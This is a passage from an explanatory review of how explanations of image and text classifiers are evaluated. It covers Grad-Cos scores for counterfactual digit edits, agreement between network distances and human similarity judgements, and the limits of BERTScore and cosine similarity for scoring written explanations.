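Delaney and colleagues remark that the digits Revise generates look almost prototypical, as the human ones do, yet the human digits score higher on Grad-Cos. The metric may be measuring a real difference that people don't notice by looking, or it may depend on something other than how typical an image looks.

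### Other possible reasons for the human lead

Averaging people's drawings could raise the Grad-Cos score even if no individual drawing is especially typical. In a linear classifier, one factor of Grad-Cos is the cosine between the two images. Suppose each person's edit consists of a shared part that points in the same direction as the prototype, and a private part that is half as long and at right angles to everything else. One person's edit then has a cosine of 0.89 with the prototype. The cosine rises to 0.98 for the average of five edits and above 0.99 for the average of 42, because averaging shrinks the private parts. The algorithms don't get this benefit because each contributes a single image.

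In a deep network, the gradient for an averaged image is not the average of the gradients, so the effect could be smaller or reversed. Overlapping strokes become grey smears, which might be unlike the network's training images, though its confidence of 0.94 suggests it classified the averaged digits easily. The direct control is to compute Grad-Cos for each of the 2,250 edits separately and then average the scores. Another is to average many images from the same algorithm, if different random starting points give different results.

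The network also assigns much more probability to the counterfactual class for the human averages than for the algorithms' images. This difference in confidence can shift Grad-Cos in either direction, even between equally typical images, so it may have made the human lead look larger or smaller than it is.

To remove the difference, researchers could continue each algorithm's search until the network is as confident about the resulting image as it is about the human edit of the same error. They could also change the metric to compare gradients of the counterfactual class's score before the softmax function converts it into a probability. In a linear classifier, the cosine between these gradients equals the similarity of the images, regardless of confidence. A deep network would still weight the layers differently for each image, but the residual would no longer enter the calculation. If people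 still outscored the algorithms, confidence could not be the main reason.

The choice of label could matter even more. The preprint gives the Grad-Cos formula for labelled images but does not specify whether the label was the intended class or the class the network assigned. The choice makes little difference when the network assigns an image to the intended counterfactual class. When it assigns a different class, using that class as the label would give the image and the prototype different labels, which could make the score strongly negative.

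Suppose eight of an algorithm's ten images reach the class and score 0.80 each. If the two failures are given the network's labels and score −0.80 each, the average is 0.48. If they are given the intended label and score 0.60 each, the average is 0.76. A set of human edits that all succeed and average 0.70 would beat the algorithm with the network's labels but lose to it with the intended label. The low confidence of CEM-PN and Revise on the doodles suggests such failures occurred.

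A fair comparison would label every image with the counterfactual class and report separately how often each method reaches that class. Repeating the comparison using only the errors that people and all four algorithms corrected would show whether failures drive the result. It would also ensure that every average covers the same doodles. Some Revise images are missing, so Revise's average is currently based on a different, possibly easier, set.

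The result also comes from one trained network per dataset. K and Søgaard found that retraining changes which examples Grad-Cos ranks highest, so the size of the human lead may change too. Researchers could test this with several newly trained networks, using the errors the networks share. They could reuse the human drawings but would have to rerun the algorithms for each network, because an image that only just crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's.

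### How far the finding extends

The program had misclassified every image in the study, so the counterfactual class was always the true class. The misread 5 was already a 5, but poorly drawn, so a person correcting it had good reason to make it more typical. The study did not test explanations of correct predictions. To explain why the program labelled a clear 3 as a 3 rather than a 5, a person would have to turn one digit into another, and might well stop at the first recognisable 5.

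An algorithm that aims for typical features might also come closer to human counterfactuals than the four algorithms that Delaney and colleagues tested. Kenny and Keane (2020) had already proposed one, called PIECE, in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*. PIECE finds activations just before the output that would be unusual for the counterfactual class (a probability below 5%). It replaces them with the values expected for that class where this would help to change the prediction. A generative network then searches for an image with matching activations.

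Kenny and Keane report that PIECE produced more plausible counterfactuals than the other methods they tried, on several measures. Keane also worked on the human comparison, which did not include PIECE. Including PIECE would test whether people's edits are unusual because people made them or because the chosen algorithms mostly looked for small changes.

The abstract of the Delaney and colleagues journal article repeats the conclusion that people make larger, meaningful edits that are closer to prototypes. It adds an analysis based on "explanation goals" to explain why people and algorithms differ. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the Grad-Cos result. Delaney and colleagues released the drawings, the weights of the trained digit network and their code, so others could run many of these checks without recruiting new participants.

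## Do distances inside a network agree with human judgements of similarity?

Distances inside a network agree with people's similarity judgements more often than chance, but the level of agreement depends on what people compare. Agreement is usually high when they spot an image from a different category, but is much lower when they compare images from the same category or match part of an image to a prototype. Grading a counterfactual tends to involve these harder comparisons, because the edited digit and the prototype are both supposed to be 5s.

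### Matching a region to a prototype

ProtoPNet and its successors show users which region of the query image lies closest to a learned prototype in latent space. This explanation makes sense only if people also see a resemblance between the two. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked crowd workers whether they did. They trained six part-prototype classifiers on photographs of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They also included ACE, which groups similar image regions into concepts but is not a classifier.

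Each screen showed two matches from different methods, with the prototype and the matching region outlined. Workers chose the match whose regions were conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "none". In a separate experiment, they judged whether the prototypes showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject. The table gives the percentage of matches and prototypes that workers accepted, from 1,984 and 1,304 comparisons respectively.

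| Method | Matches accepted | Prototypes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 43.0% | 95.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 40.4% | 65.5% |
| SPARROW | 36.7% | 51.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 35.0% | 60.3% |
| ProtoTree | 35.0% | 89.6% |
| ProtoPool | 31.7% | 61.1% |
| ACE | 30.6% | 53.3% |

Workers accepted nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches, so unclear prototypes cannot be the main reason workers rejected the matches. The ranking of the methods is less certain. If the comparisons were evenly divided, each method was judged about 570 times, so its acceptance rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

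The percentages also depend on what else was on the screen. Workers accepted each of the six classifiers' matches less often beside ACE's than overall. ACE had the weakest matches, so the classifiers should have done best beside it if workers had simply picked the better match. Perhaps one poor match made workers more inclined to answer "none". Davoodi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for matches chosen by another person or at random, so it is hard to tell how far 43% is from the best or worst possible result.

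They suggest that the rates are low because a classifier only needs the query to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, even if the query and prototype look quite different. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on seven classes of animals with one prototype per class, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. Nauta (2023), in *PIP-Net*, similarly suspects that the gap arises because earlier models encourage interpretability only at the level of whole classes.

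In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the similarity of such matches and compared the ratings with the networks' own scores. They used photographs of birds and recruited 50 participants for each study. For ProtoTree, the ratings and scores were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two versions of the task, and neither was statistically significant.

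Kim and colleagues conclude that human and model similarity differ, but the ProtoPNet result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what the reported correlations would give with only ten data points, probably the ten prototypes in each explanation, ranked from closest match to least close. If so, a negative correlation would mean that people and the network agreed, and −0.52 would be moderate agreement. With ten points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.65 to be significant.

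Davoodi and colleagues object that people interpret rating scales differently, and that the usual rectangles around matching regions can cover more than the network responded to. Both problems would weaken a correlation between network distances and human ratings. They drew tighter outlines, but this may not fully solve the problem with the rectangles. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, point out that the image area that influences a match is much larger than the highlighted patch. People may therefore reject some matches because they are looking at a different area from the one the network compared.

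People can identify the class from these explanations without seeing the resemblance. Davoodi and colleagues showed participants ProtoPNet's ten strongest matches, with a class number and a relative confidence for each. Participants worked out which class the network had predicted 96% of the time, but they could have done so by counting class numbers. In a study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 15 users choosing from ten classes identified the right one from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but only 27% of the prototypes were rated fully useful for this.

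Recognising a network's errors is harder. Kim and colleagues showed participants four possible predictions with their explanations and asked which was correct. On images the network had classified correctly, participants chose the right answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. When they saw one prediction at a time, they believed 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 54% of its incorrect ones, compared with 66% and 63% for ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues attribute this trust to confirmation bias, but no group judged predictions without explanations, so some participants may have trusted the model even without them.

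### Changes that people barely notice

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues found that changes invisible to people can move an image substantially in latent space, so latent distance does not always match human perception. They took bird photographs that a ProtoPNet classified correctly and searched for small changes that would make a prototype match the wrong place, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head, although the network still predicted the right species.

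The search covered 200 photographs for each of two networks and tried the five prototypes that best matched each photograph. At least one prototype moved to a new place in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for the other. Training the networks on deliberately altered images lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

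These are worst-case results, because ordinary noise would rarely have such a precise effect. But a counterfactual method that minimises the distance to a prototype runs a similar search, so it could shrink the distance without making the image look more like the prototype.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested JPEG compression by compressing every training image of 100 of the 200 bird species. When they then gave the networks uncompressed test images, similarity to the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply, and overall accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. Only half of the species had compressed training images, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

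The networks had apparently learned to use traces of compression to recognise species. The drop in similarity therefore reflected a real difference in how the networks processed the two versions of each photograph, even though the versions looked alike to people. A metric can disagree with human judgement because it accurately reflects something odd that the network learned. Compressing images at random during training brought the two accuracies to within two percentage points of each other.

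Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask participants whether they could see the changes. This omission matters little for the noise, but the compression was strong enough that some people might have noticed it.

### How much agreement is possible?

People disagree about similarity, so a metric cannot match every answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million judgements that Hebart and colleagues had collected from 5,301 people. For each judgement, a person saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people may disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra.

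To measure how much people disagree, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets. If 15 of 25 people pick the table, the best prediction is the table, which matches 60% of the answers. Across the triplets, the highest possible accuracy was about 67%, while guessing would give 33%. A metric that agrees with people 60% of the time on this task is therefore close to the maximum.

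Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the cosine between a network's activations for each pair of images in a triplet. They took the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, hardly predicted its agreement with people (correlation 0.10). Size and architecture also made little difference, but the training data and the loss function mattered.

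The best layer also depends on the task. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the closest agreement in a network's final layers. They note, however, that the middle layers of small networks do best on judgements about distorted versions of one image, such as those Zhang and colleagues collected. A layer chosen because it matches people on one kind of comparison may therefore be the wrong one for another.

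Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected ratings instead of choices. They used six sets of 120 photographs, and ten people rated the similarity of each pair within a set from 0 to 10, for a total of 428,400 ratings. The researchers compared the average ratings with dot products between activations in the last hidden layer of VGG, an image classifier. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that the network explained, before and after an adjustment described below. The last column gives the reliability of the human ratings, a rough ceiling on how much the network could explain.

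| Photographs | Original network | Adjusted, tested on new images | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

People agreed with one another fairly well about furniture, so the low score of 0.19 is mostly due to the network. For fruits and vegetables, human disagreement explains more of the shortfall. Even for animals, where the network did best, people's ratings formed clear groups of related species that were missing from the network's activations.

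Similarity differs from typicality, since two unusual 5s may closely resemble each other without either being a good example of a 5. Peterson and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lake and colleagues as an early success in predicting people's typicality ratings from deep networks. Such ratings would be a better check on a prototype score than similarity judgements, because they measure how well an image represents its class.

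### Fitting the distance to human judgements

Peterson and colleagues raised the agreement by giving each unit in the layer its own weight. If $f_{ik}$ is the activation of unit $k$ for image $i$, the adjusted similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,f_{ik}\,f_{jk}$$

They chose the weights $w_k$ to predict the human ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

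Suppose one unit responds to green texture and another to animals. A lizard has activations (3, 1), a leaf (3, 0) and a dog (0, 2). The lizard's dot product is 9 with the leaf and 2 with the dog, so by this measure the lizard is more similar to the leaf. Weighting the texture unit by 0.1 and the animal unit by 3 changes the similarities to 0.9 and 6, which makes the lizard more similar to the dog.

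Because thousands of weights are fitted, the result can depend heavily on the images used. Peterson and colleagues tested the adjusted network on new pairs of furniture images. When the individual images had appeared in other pairs during fitting, the network explained 0.67 of the variation in human judgements, slightly above the human reliability of 0.65. When the images were entirely new, it explained 0.35. Weights that were fitted to animals explained 0.02 of the variation for furniture.

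Fitting the same weights to all six sets of photographs doubled the variation explained, from 0.30 to 0.60. Peterson and colleagues report similar success when they fitted the weights to five sets and predicted the sixth. However, their scores for fruits and vegetables are above the human reliability for those sets, so this result needs checking.

Later researchers fitted a full linear transformation, which can also combine units. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used 4.70 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. The answers covered photographs of 1,854 objects, so they contained little information about how, say, one dog differs from another. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes an extra term in the fitting that preserves the network's original similarities between close neighbours.

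In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the networks themselves. They first fitted a transformation of one large model, the teacher, to human odd-one-out answers. The teacher reached 61.7% accuracy, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They used the teacher to label many new triplets of ImageNet images and trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

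The networks were tested against new odd-one-out answers from 473 people for three types of triplet. Some triplets contained images from broadly different categories, some from a single category, and some tested whether people noticed a category boundary. The table gives the range of scores across networks.

| Triplet | Original networks | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
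| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Single category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some networks score higher than people because the two scores use different comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each person's answers with the majority answers of the other people, but each network's answers with the majority answers of everyone. If four out of five people pick the dog, a network that picks the dog scores 100% on that triplet, while the people average 80%. Disagreement among people limits how well anyone can predict an individual's answer, but a network can still match the majority more often than a typical person does.

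The original networks agreed best with people at category boundaries, which is close to what classifiers learn to detect. Most did much worse within a category. The triplets used photographs, so the figures may not apply to handwritten digits, but they suggest that a latent distance could be quite good for detecting whether an edited digit has become a 5 and less good for predicting which of two 5s people would find closer to a prototype.

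An adjusted distance can misrepresent how the original network classifies images. Reweighting changes the measured similarities but not the predictions, because the output layer still receives the original activations. Suppose the classifier relies on green texture and labels the lizard a leaf. The adjusted distance places the lizard near the dog, as people would, which makes it more plausible but less faithful to the network, because it hides the reason for the error.

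Fine-tuning changes the network's behaviour. In tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, it improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where the networks had to learn each class from a single example. This may be a good reason to use the fine-tuned network, but an explanation based on its latent space describes its predictions rather than the original network's. For the original network, a researcher could use the adjusted distance to estimate how people would judge an explanation, and report it separately from any measure of faithfulness.

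### Would Grad-Cos agree with people?

None of these studies measured similarity with loss gradients, so they provide no direct evidence that Grad-Cos agrees with human judgements. Delaney and colleagues found that human edits have higher Grad-Cos with prototypes, but this is evidence that the edits are more typical only if Grad-Cos reflects what people consider typical.

Results for activations may not hold for Grad-Cos, which also needs labels. In a linear classifier, Grad-Cos equals the cosine between the residuals multiplied by the cosine between the images. Suppose such a classifier gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.90 for cat and 0.09 for dog, a dog photograph 0.90 for dog and 0.09 for cat, and a candelabra photograph 0.90 for candelabra and 0.09 for lamp. For each photograph, the remaining 0.01 is split equally between the other two classes. These invented probabilities give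 the following residual cosines.

| Pair | Predicted labels | All labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cat and candelabra | −0.01 | 0.53 |
| Dog and candelabra | −0.01 | 0.58 |

With the predicted labels, the cat and the dog are the least similar pair under Grad-Cos, provided that all the images have reasonably similar positive cosines with one another. This is because training on the cat shifts probability from dog to cat, and training on the dog does the opposite. The candelabra would therefore never be the odd one out under Grad-Cos, although almost everyone would choose it. If all three photographs have the label "dog", the cat and the dog become the closest pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out.

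A test of Grad-Cos should therefore use the same labels as the comparison it is meant to support. For the misread 5, researchers could show people a prototype of a 5 and two edits, and ask which edit is closer to the prototype. The researchers would then compute Grad-Cos with all three images labelled as 5s, and check how often the edit people chose also has the higher similarity to the prototype. Asking several people about each pair of edits would show how often people agree with each other, which gives a ceiling for the metric. Computing pixel and activation similarity for the same images would show whether gradients add anything. Choosing edits with nearly identical predicted probabilities would also help rule out differences between the residuals as an explanation for the result.

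## Can embedding similarity score explanations written in words?

An explanation can also be a sentence, such as "this is a 3 because the top bar is short". Researchers often score such a sentence by its similarity to one a person wrote about the same case. These scores agree only loosely with people's ratings, and a sentence that denies the true cause can score higher than a good paraphrase.

The vectors usually come from a separate language model, called an encoder, rather than from the model whose prediction is being explained. The score is therefore at most evidence about how plausible the explanation is.

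### From two texts to one number

The simpler method turns each text into a single vector, called a sentence embedding, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. *Re2* (2025) applies this method to peer reviews, using an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings closer together.

BERTScore compares the texts token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, take the vectors from language models such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. The vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has different vectors beside "river" and "loan". Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the token vectors of the human reference and $c_1,\dots,c_m$ those of the machine's text. Each token is matched with the most similar token in the other text:

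$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(r_i,c_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(r_i,c_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is low if the machine's text leaves out something in the reference, and precision, $P$, is low if it adds something the reference lacks. Most people report $F$, which combines the two.

Suppose the reference is "wet grass" and the machine's text is "damp green lawn", with these invented cosines:

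| | damp | green | lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| grass | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

"Wet" matches "damp" and "grass" matches "lawn", so recall is 0.85. Precision also includes the similarity of 0.6 for "green", which lowers it to 0.77. $F$ is therefore 0.81. A score based on shared words would be zero.

Embedding similarity is attractive mainly because it tolerates rewording. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars", and two older metrics based on word overlap score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

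### When the explanation denies the cause

Two explanations can share nearly all their words but disagree about the cause. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People gave a paraphrase, which says a polar bear study may boost the fight against obesity, a similarity rating of 0.96 out of 1. Cao used nine sentence encoders to compare the original with the paraphrase and with a simple negation. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight encoders placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth gave a tie.

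This pair is worse than average. Across pairs that people rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which match in most respects but may differ in some details, the paraphrase was closer about half the time. A machine's explanation will rarely be a near-perfect paraphrase of the human one, so the second figure is probably more relevant.

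Cao points out that the usual rating scale for sentence similarity mainly measures topic, which a sentence and its negation share. A high cosine between the two is therefore reasonable for a search engine, but it is a serious fault in a score for explanations, where a single "not" can turn the right cause into the wrong one.

The BERTScore formula has a similar weakness. If a machine copies a nine-word reference and inserts "not", every word of the reference still matches its copy. The added word affects only precision, where it is one of ten tokens, so even a cosine of 0 for that word would lower precision by at most a tenth. The vectors of the other words also shift, because the encoder reads the whole sentence, but apparently not enough to lower the score much. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews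 several earlier tests in which BERTScore stayed high for negated sentences.

An optional weighting in BERTScore could make this worse. It multiplies each token's match by the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain the token, so rare words count for more. A word found in one reference in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, while "not" would have a weight of 1.1 if a third of the references contained it.

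Training can make an encoder respond to negation. Anschütz and colleagues fine-tuned one on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. Its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, on a scale where an unrelated sentence scores about 1. Its sensitivity to a changed number rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, so an explanation with the wrong quantity would still score as a close match. The encoder's average score on finding relevant documents also fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Cao doesn't retrain the encoder, but gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, and only for tasks where negation matters.

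### Agreement with human ratings

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain three diagrams in their own words. Each diagram was a Bayesian network, which shows how events affect one another's probability, for example how a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Another 56 people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations that divided the raters and compared the remaining 142 with top-rated references.

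*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) tested machine-written explanations. Four models answered questions about images, or judged whether a statement fitted an image, and justified each answer in a sentence. For each explanation, three people judged whether it justified the answer, choosing "yes" (scored 1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). The sample had 3,566 explanations from three datasets, all for answers the model got right.

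The table gives the Spearman rank correlations between these ratings and three metrics. BLEU-1 counts shared words, and METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms.

| Ratings | BERTScore | METEOR | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams, informativeness | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Diagrams, clarity | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Images, all three datasets | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| VQA-X (questions about photographs) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
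| e-SNLI-VE (statements about photographs) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| VCR (questions about film scenes) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

BERTScore does better than METEOR on the diagrams, but the two are practically equal on the much larger set of machine explanations. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the correlations are lowest on VCR because its explanations are more speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing.

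Disagreement among raters accounts for part of the shortfall. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Clinciu's raters reached only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even after the disputed explanations were removed. Removing them probably also made the task easier for the metrics.

Two explanations with the same BERTScore, 0.20, received very different ratings for informativeness and clarity. One participant explained that the harvest and the available subsidies determine a product's cost, and that the cost determines whether anyone buys it. Raters gave this explanation 7 for both qualities. Another participant wrote "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and received 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity.

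Embedding similarity also reduces many qualities of an explanation to a single number. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) lists more than twenty qualities that researchers have looked for in explanations, including completeness, conciseness and factuality. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), people rated explanations of answers to commonsense questions on a scale from 1 to 3. BERTScore agreed well with their ratings of grammar but clearly disagreed with their ratings of sufficiency and conciseness.

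Researchers still use similarity to human text to judge large language models. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) measures the plausibility of models' explanations of their own answers with BARTScore, another metric that compares a text with a human reference. The closest recent evidence on human ratings comes from related kinds of writing. *BenGER* (2026) compares metrics with grades for solutions to German law problems, which must set out legal reasoning. For 15 solutions by language models, BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the average grade from reviewers who did not know who wrote them. With so few solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.85. When a language model did the grading, the correlation was 0.48 on 180 solutions, and 0.37 and 0.26 on two sets of more than 6,000.

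*Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) compares metrics with human scores for how well summaries cover the main arguments in a debate. BERTScore's correlation with the human scores was 0.25 across topics and 0.40 within them. These figures are close to those from 2021, although summaries, unlike many explanations, have a source text to check against.

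Averages over many texts agree with human ratings better than single scores, because much of the noise cancels out. For translations into English, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that systems' average BERTScores correlated with human ratings of those systems at about 0.99 for six of seven languages, and at 0.50 for Turkish. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), the average BERTScores of 32 system configurations for continuing stories had a rank correlation of 0.70 with scores from language-model judges. BERTScore may therefore be adequate for choosing between two systems even when it is unreliable for scoring a single explanation.

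However, a system that scores higher by this standard may not produce more useful explanations. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of a small language model that explained answers to commonsense questions. The first version had an average BERTScore of 0.31, and human raters found valid reasoning in 29% of its explanations. The second had an average BERTScore of 0.25, and raters found valid reasoning in 11%. Kunz and colleagues then trained a classifier to choose answers using each version's explanations. Its accuracy was 46.0% with the first version's explanations and 46.8% with the second's.

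### Objections to the cosine itself

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosine between two learned vectors can be arbitrary. It studies linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which give each user and each film a vector and predict interest from the dot product. With one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate by 10 for every user and dividing it by 10 for every film changes neither the predictions nor the objective, but it can change the cosines.

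Rescaling does change the cosines between films. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.98. All three versions make the same recommendations, so nothing in the training data favours one over another. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues find an allowed rescaling that makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0.

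The cosines are unique under another common objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately. Steck and colleagues add that unique cosines need not be the best measure of meaning. Their proof covers only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may be regularised in different ways.

One remedy they propose is to train the model on the cosine itself, so that any rescaling that changes the cosines also changes the training loss. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading, also makes such training a condition for using cosine to measure meaning. Another remedy is to normalise the data or the vectors before or during training. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training does not help, because the cosine already does that.

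The objection is therefore weaker against sentence encoders trained for cosine similarity than against BERTScore, whose underlying models learned to predict words. BERTScore does have an empirical defence, because Zhang, Kishore and colleagues chose the layer of each model whose scores agreed best with human judgements of translations. An arbitrary scale can still be useful if it agrees with human judgements, but a layer chosen for translations may not suit explanations.

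Embeddings also tend to cluster in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. In Cao's data, one family of encoders gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people had rated below 0.2. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a vector of length 3 that is the same for all texts and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that is specific to the text. If the specific vectors of two texts are perpendicular to each other, the texts have nothing particular in common, but their cosine is still 0.9.

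Zhang, Kishore and colleagues correct for this by calibrating against unrelated text. They average BERTScore over a million random pairs of sentences from the web to get a baseline $b$, and report

$$\hat{F}=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

If $b$ is 0.9, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.5. This rescaling makes scores easier to read but cannot change which of two explanations ranks higher.

Crowding can also affect the ranking. In the same example, suppose a detailed explanation has an individual part that points in the same direction as the reference's but is three times as long. Its cosine with the reference is 0.89, lower than the 0.95 of a bland sentence with no individual part. Subtracting the shared part from every vector before taking the cosine would fix this case, but rescaling would not. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine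 is reliable for a given encoder.

Word frequency also distorts cosine scores. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT vectors underestimate how similar people judge common words to be. An explanation could therefore score lower just because it uses common words.

Random web sentences are also an easy baseline to beat, because explanations of bird photographs all mention beaks and wings. A stricter baseline is a fixed text that ignores the input. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) tested this baseline on systems that reconstruct language from brain recordings and found that fixed outputs received substantial BERTScores. For explanations, a researcher could score the human explanation of one photograph against the reference for another photograph of the same kind. Only the margin by which a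 machine's explanation beats that score is evidence that it fits its own photograph.

### One reference among many acceptable explanations

Kayser and colleagues give the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" with the answer "Yes". One person might point to her big smile, and another might say her team has just scored. Both explanations are correct, but they share almost no content. If the only reference mentions the smile, a machine explanation that mentions the goal will get a low score, and a better encoder won't help because the two sentences mean different things. A low score against a single reference is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is bad.

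The value of a high score depends on the quality of the reference explanation. Kunz and colleagues had three people check human-written explanations from the dataset they used for commonsense questions, and found valid reasoning in only 49% of them. A machine explanation that closely matched one without valid reasoning would still score well. Clinciu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing top-rated explanations as references, which improves their quality but does not make them more varied.

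Collecting several references for each case makes a valid explanation more likely to match one of them. Researchers usually compare the machine's text with each reference and keep the highest score, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does for peer reviews written with language models. Averaging the scores would favour vague explanations. Suppose an explanation that mentions the smile scores 0.90 against the smile reference and 0.30 against the goal reference, while a vague one scores 0.65 against both. Keeping the highest score ranks the specific explanation first, but averaging ranks the vague one first, by 0.65 to 0.60.

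Highest scores based on different numbers of references are not comparable, as with the nearest of several prototypes. Each new reference also adds a sentence that a negated or mistaken explanation might happen to resemble.

With several reference explanations per answer, a researcher can also measure how well people match one another. If five people explain each answer, the researcher can score each person's explanation against the other four, then score the machine's explanation against sets of four. If people's explanations score little better than explanations written for other cases, the metric cannot distinguish good explanations from irrelevant ones on that task, whatever the machine's score.

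## Is an explanation better for being close to a prototype or to a human's answer?

An example close to a prototype, or to what a person would have drawn, is easier to recognise, but experiments on what people learn from examples give little reason to assume that this makes it more useful. In the most direct comparison so far, people did slightly better with the smallest change that improved the result than with a more realistic example.

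### Why a typical example might explain more

People can only learn from a counterfactual if they can see what changed. If an algorithm corrects the label of the misread 5 by altering pixels too faintly to notice, the viewer sees the same digit twice with two different labels and learns only that the program is unreliable. A redrawn 5 with a longer top bar at least points to a feature that people can name. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a postbox for a red light. The explanation could be that the car would have got it right if the round postbox had been square. An engineer could then check whether shape was the problem.

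A counterfactual that changes only a single detail may also strike people as incomplete. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes to explanations that named only one, and another in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes.

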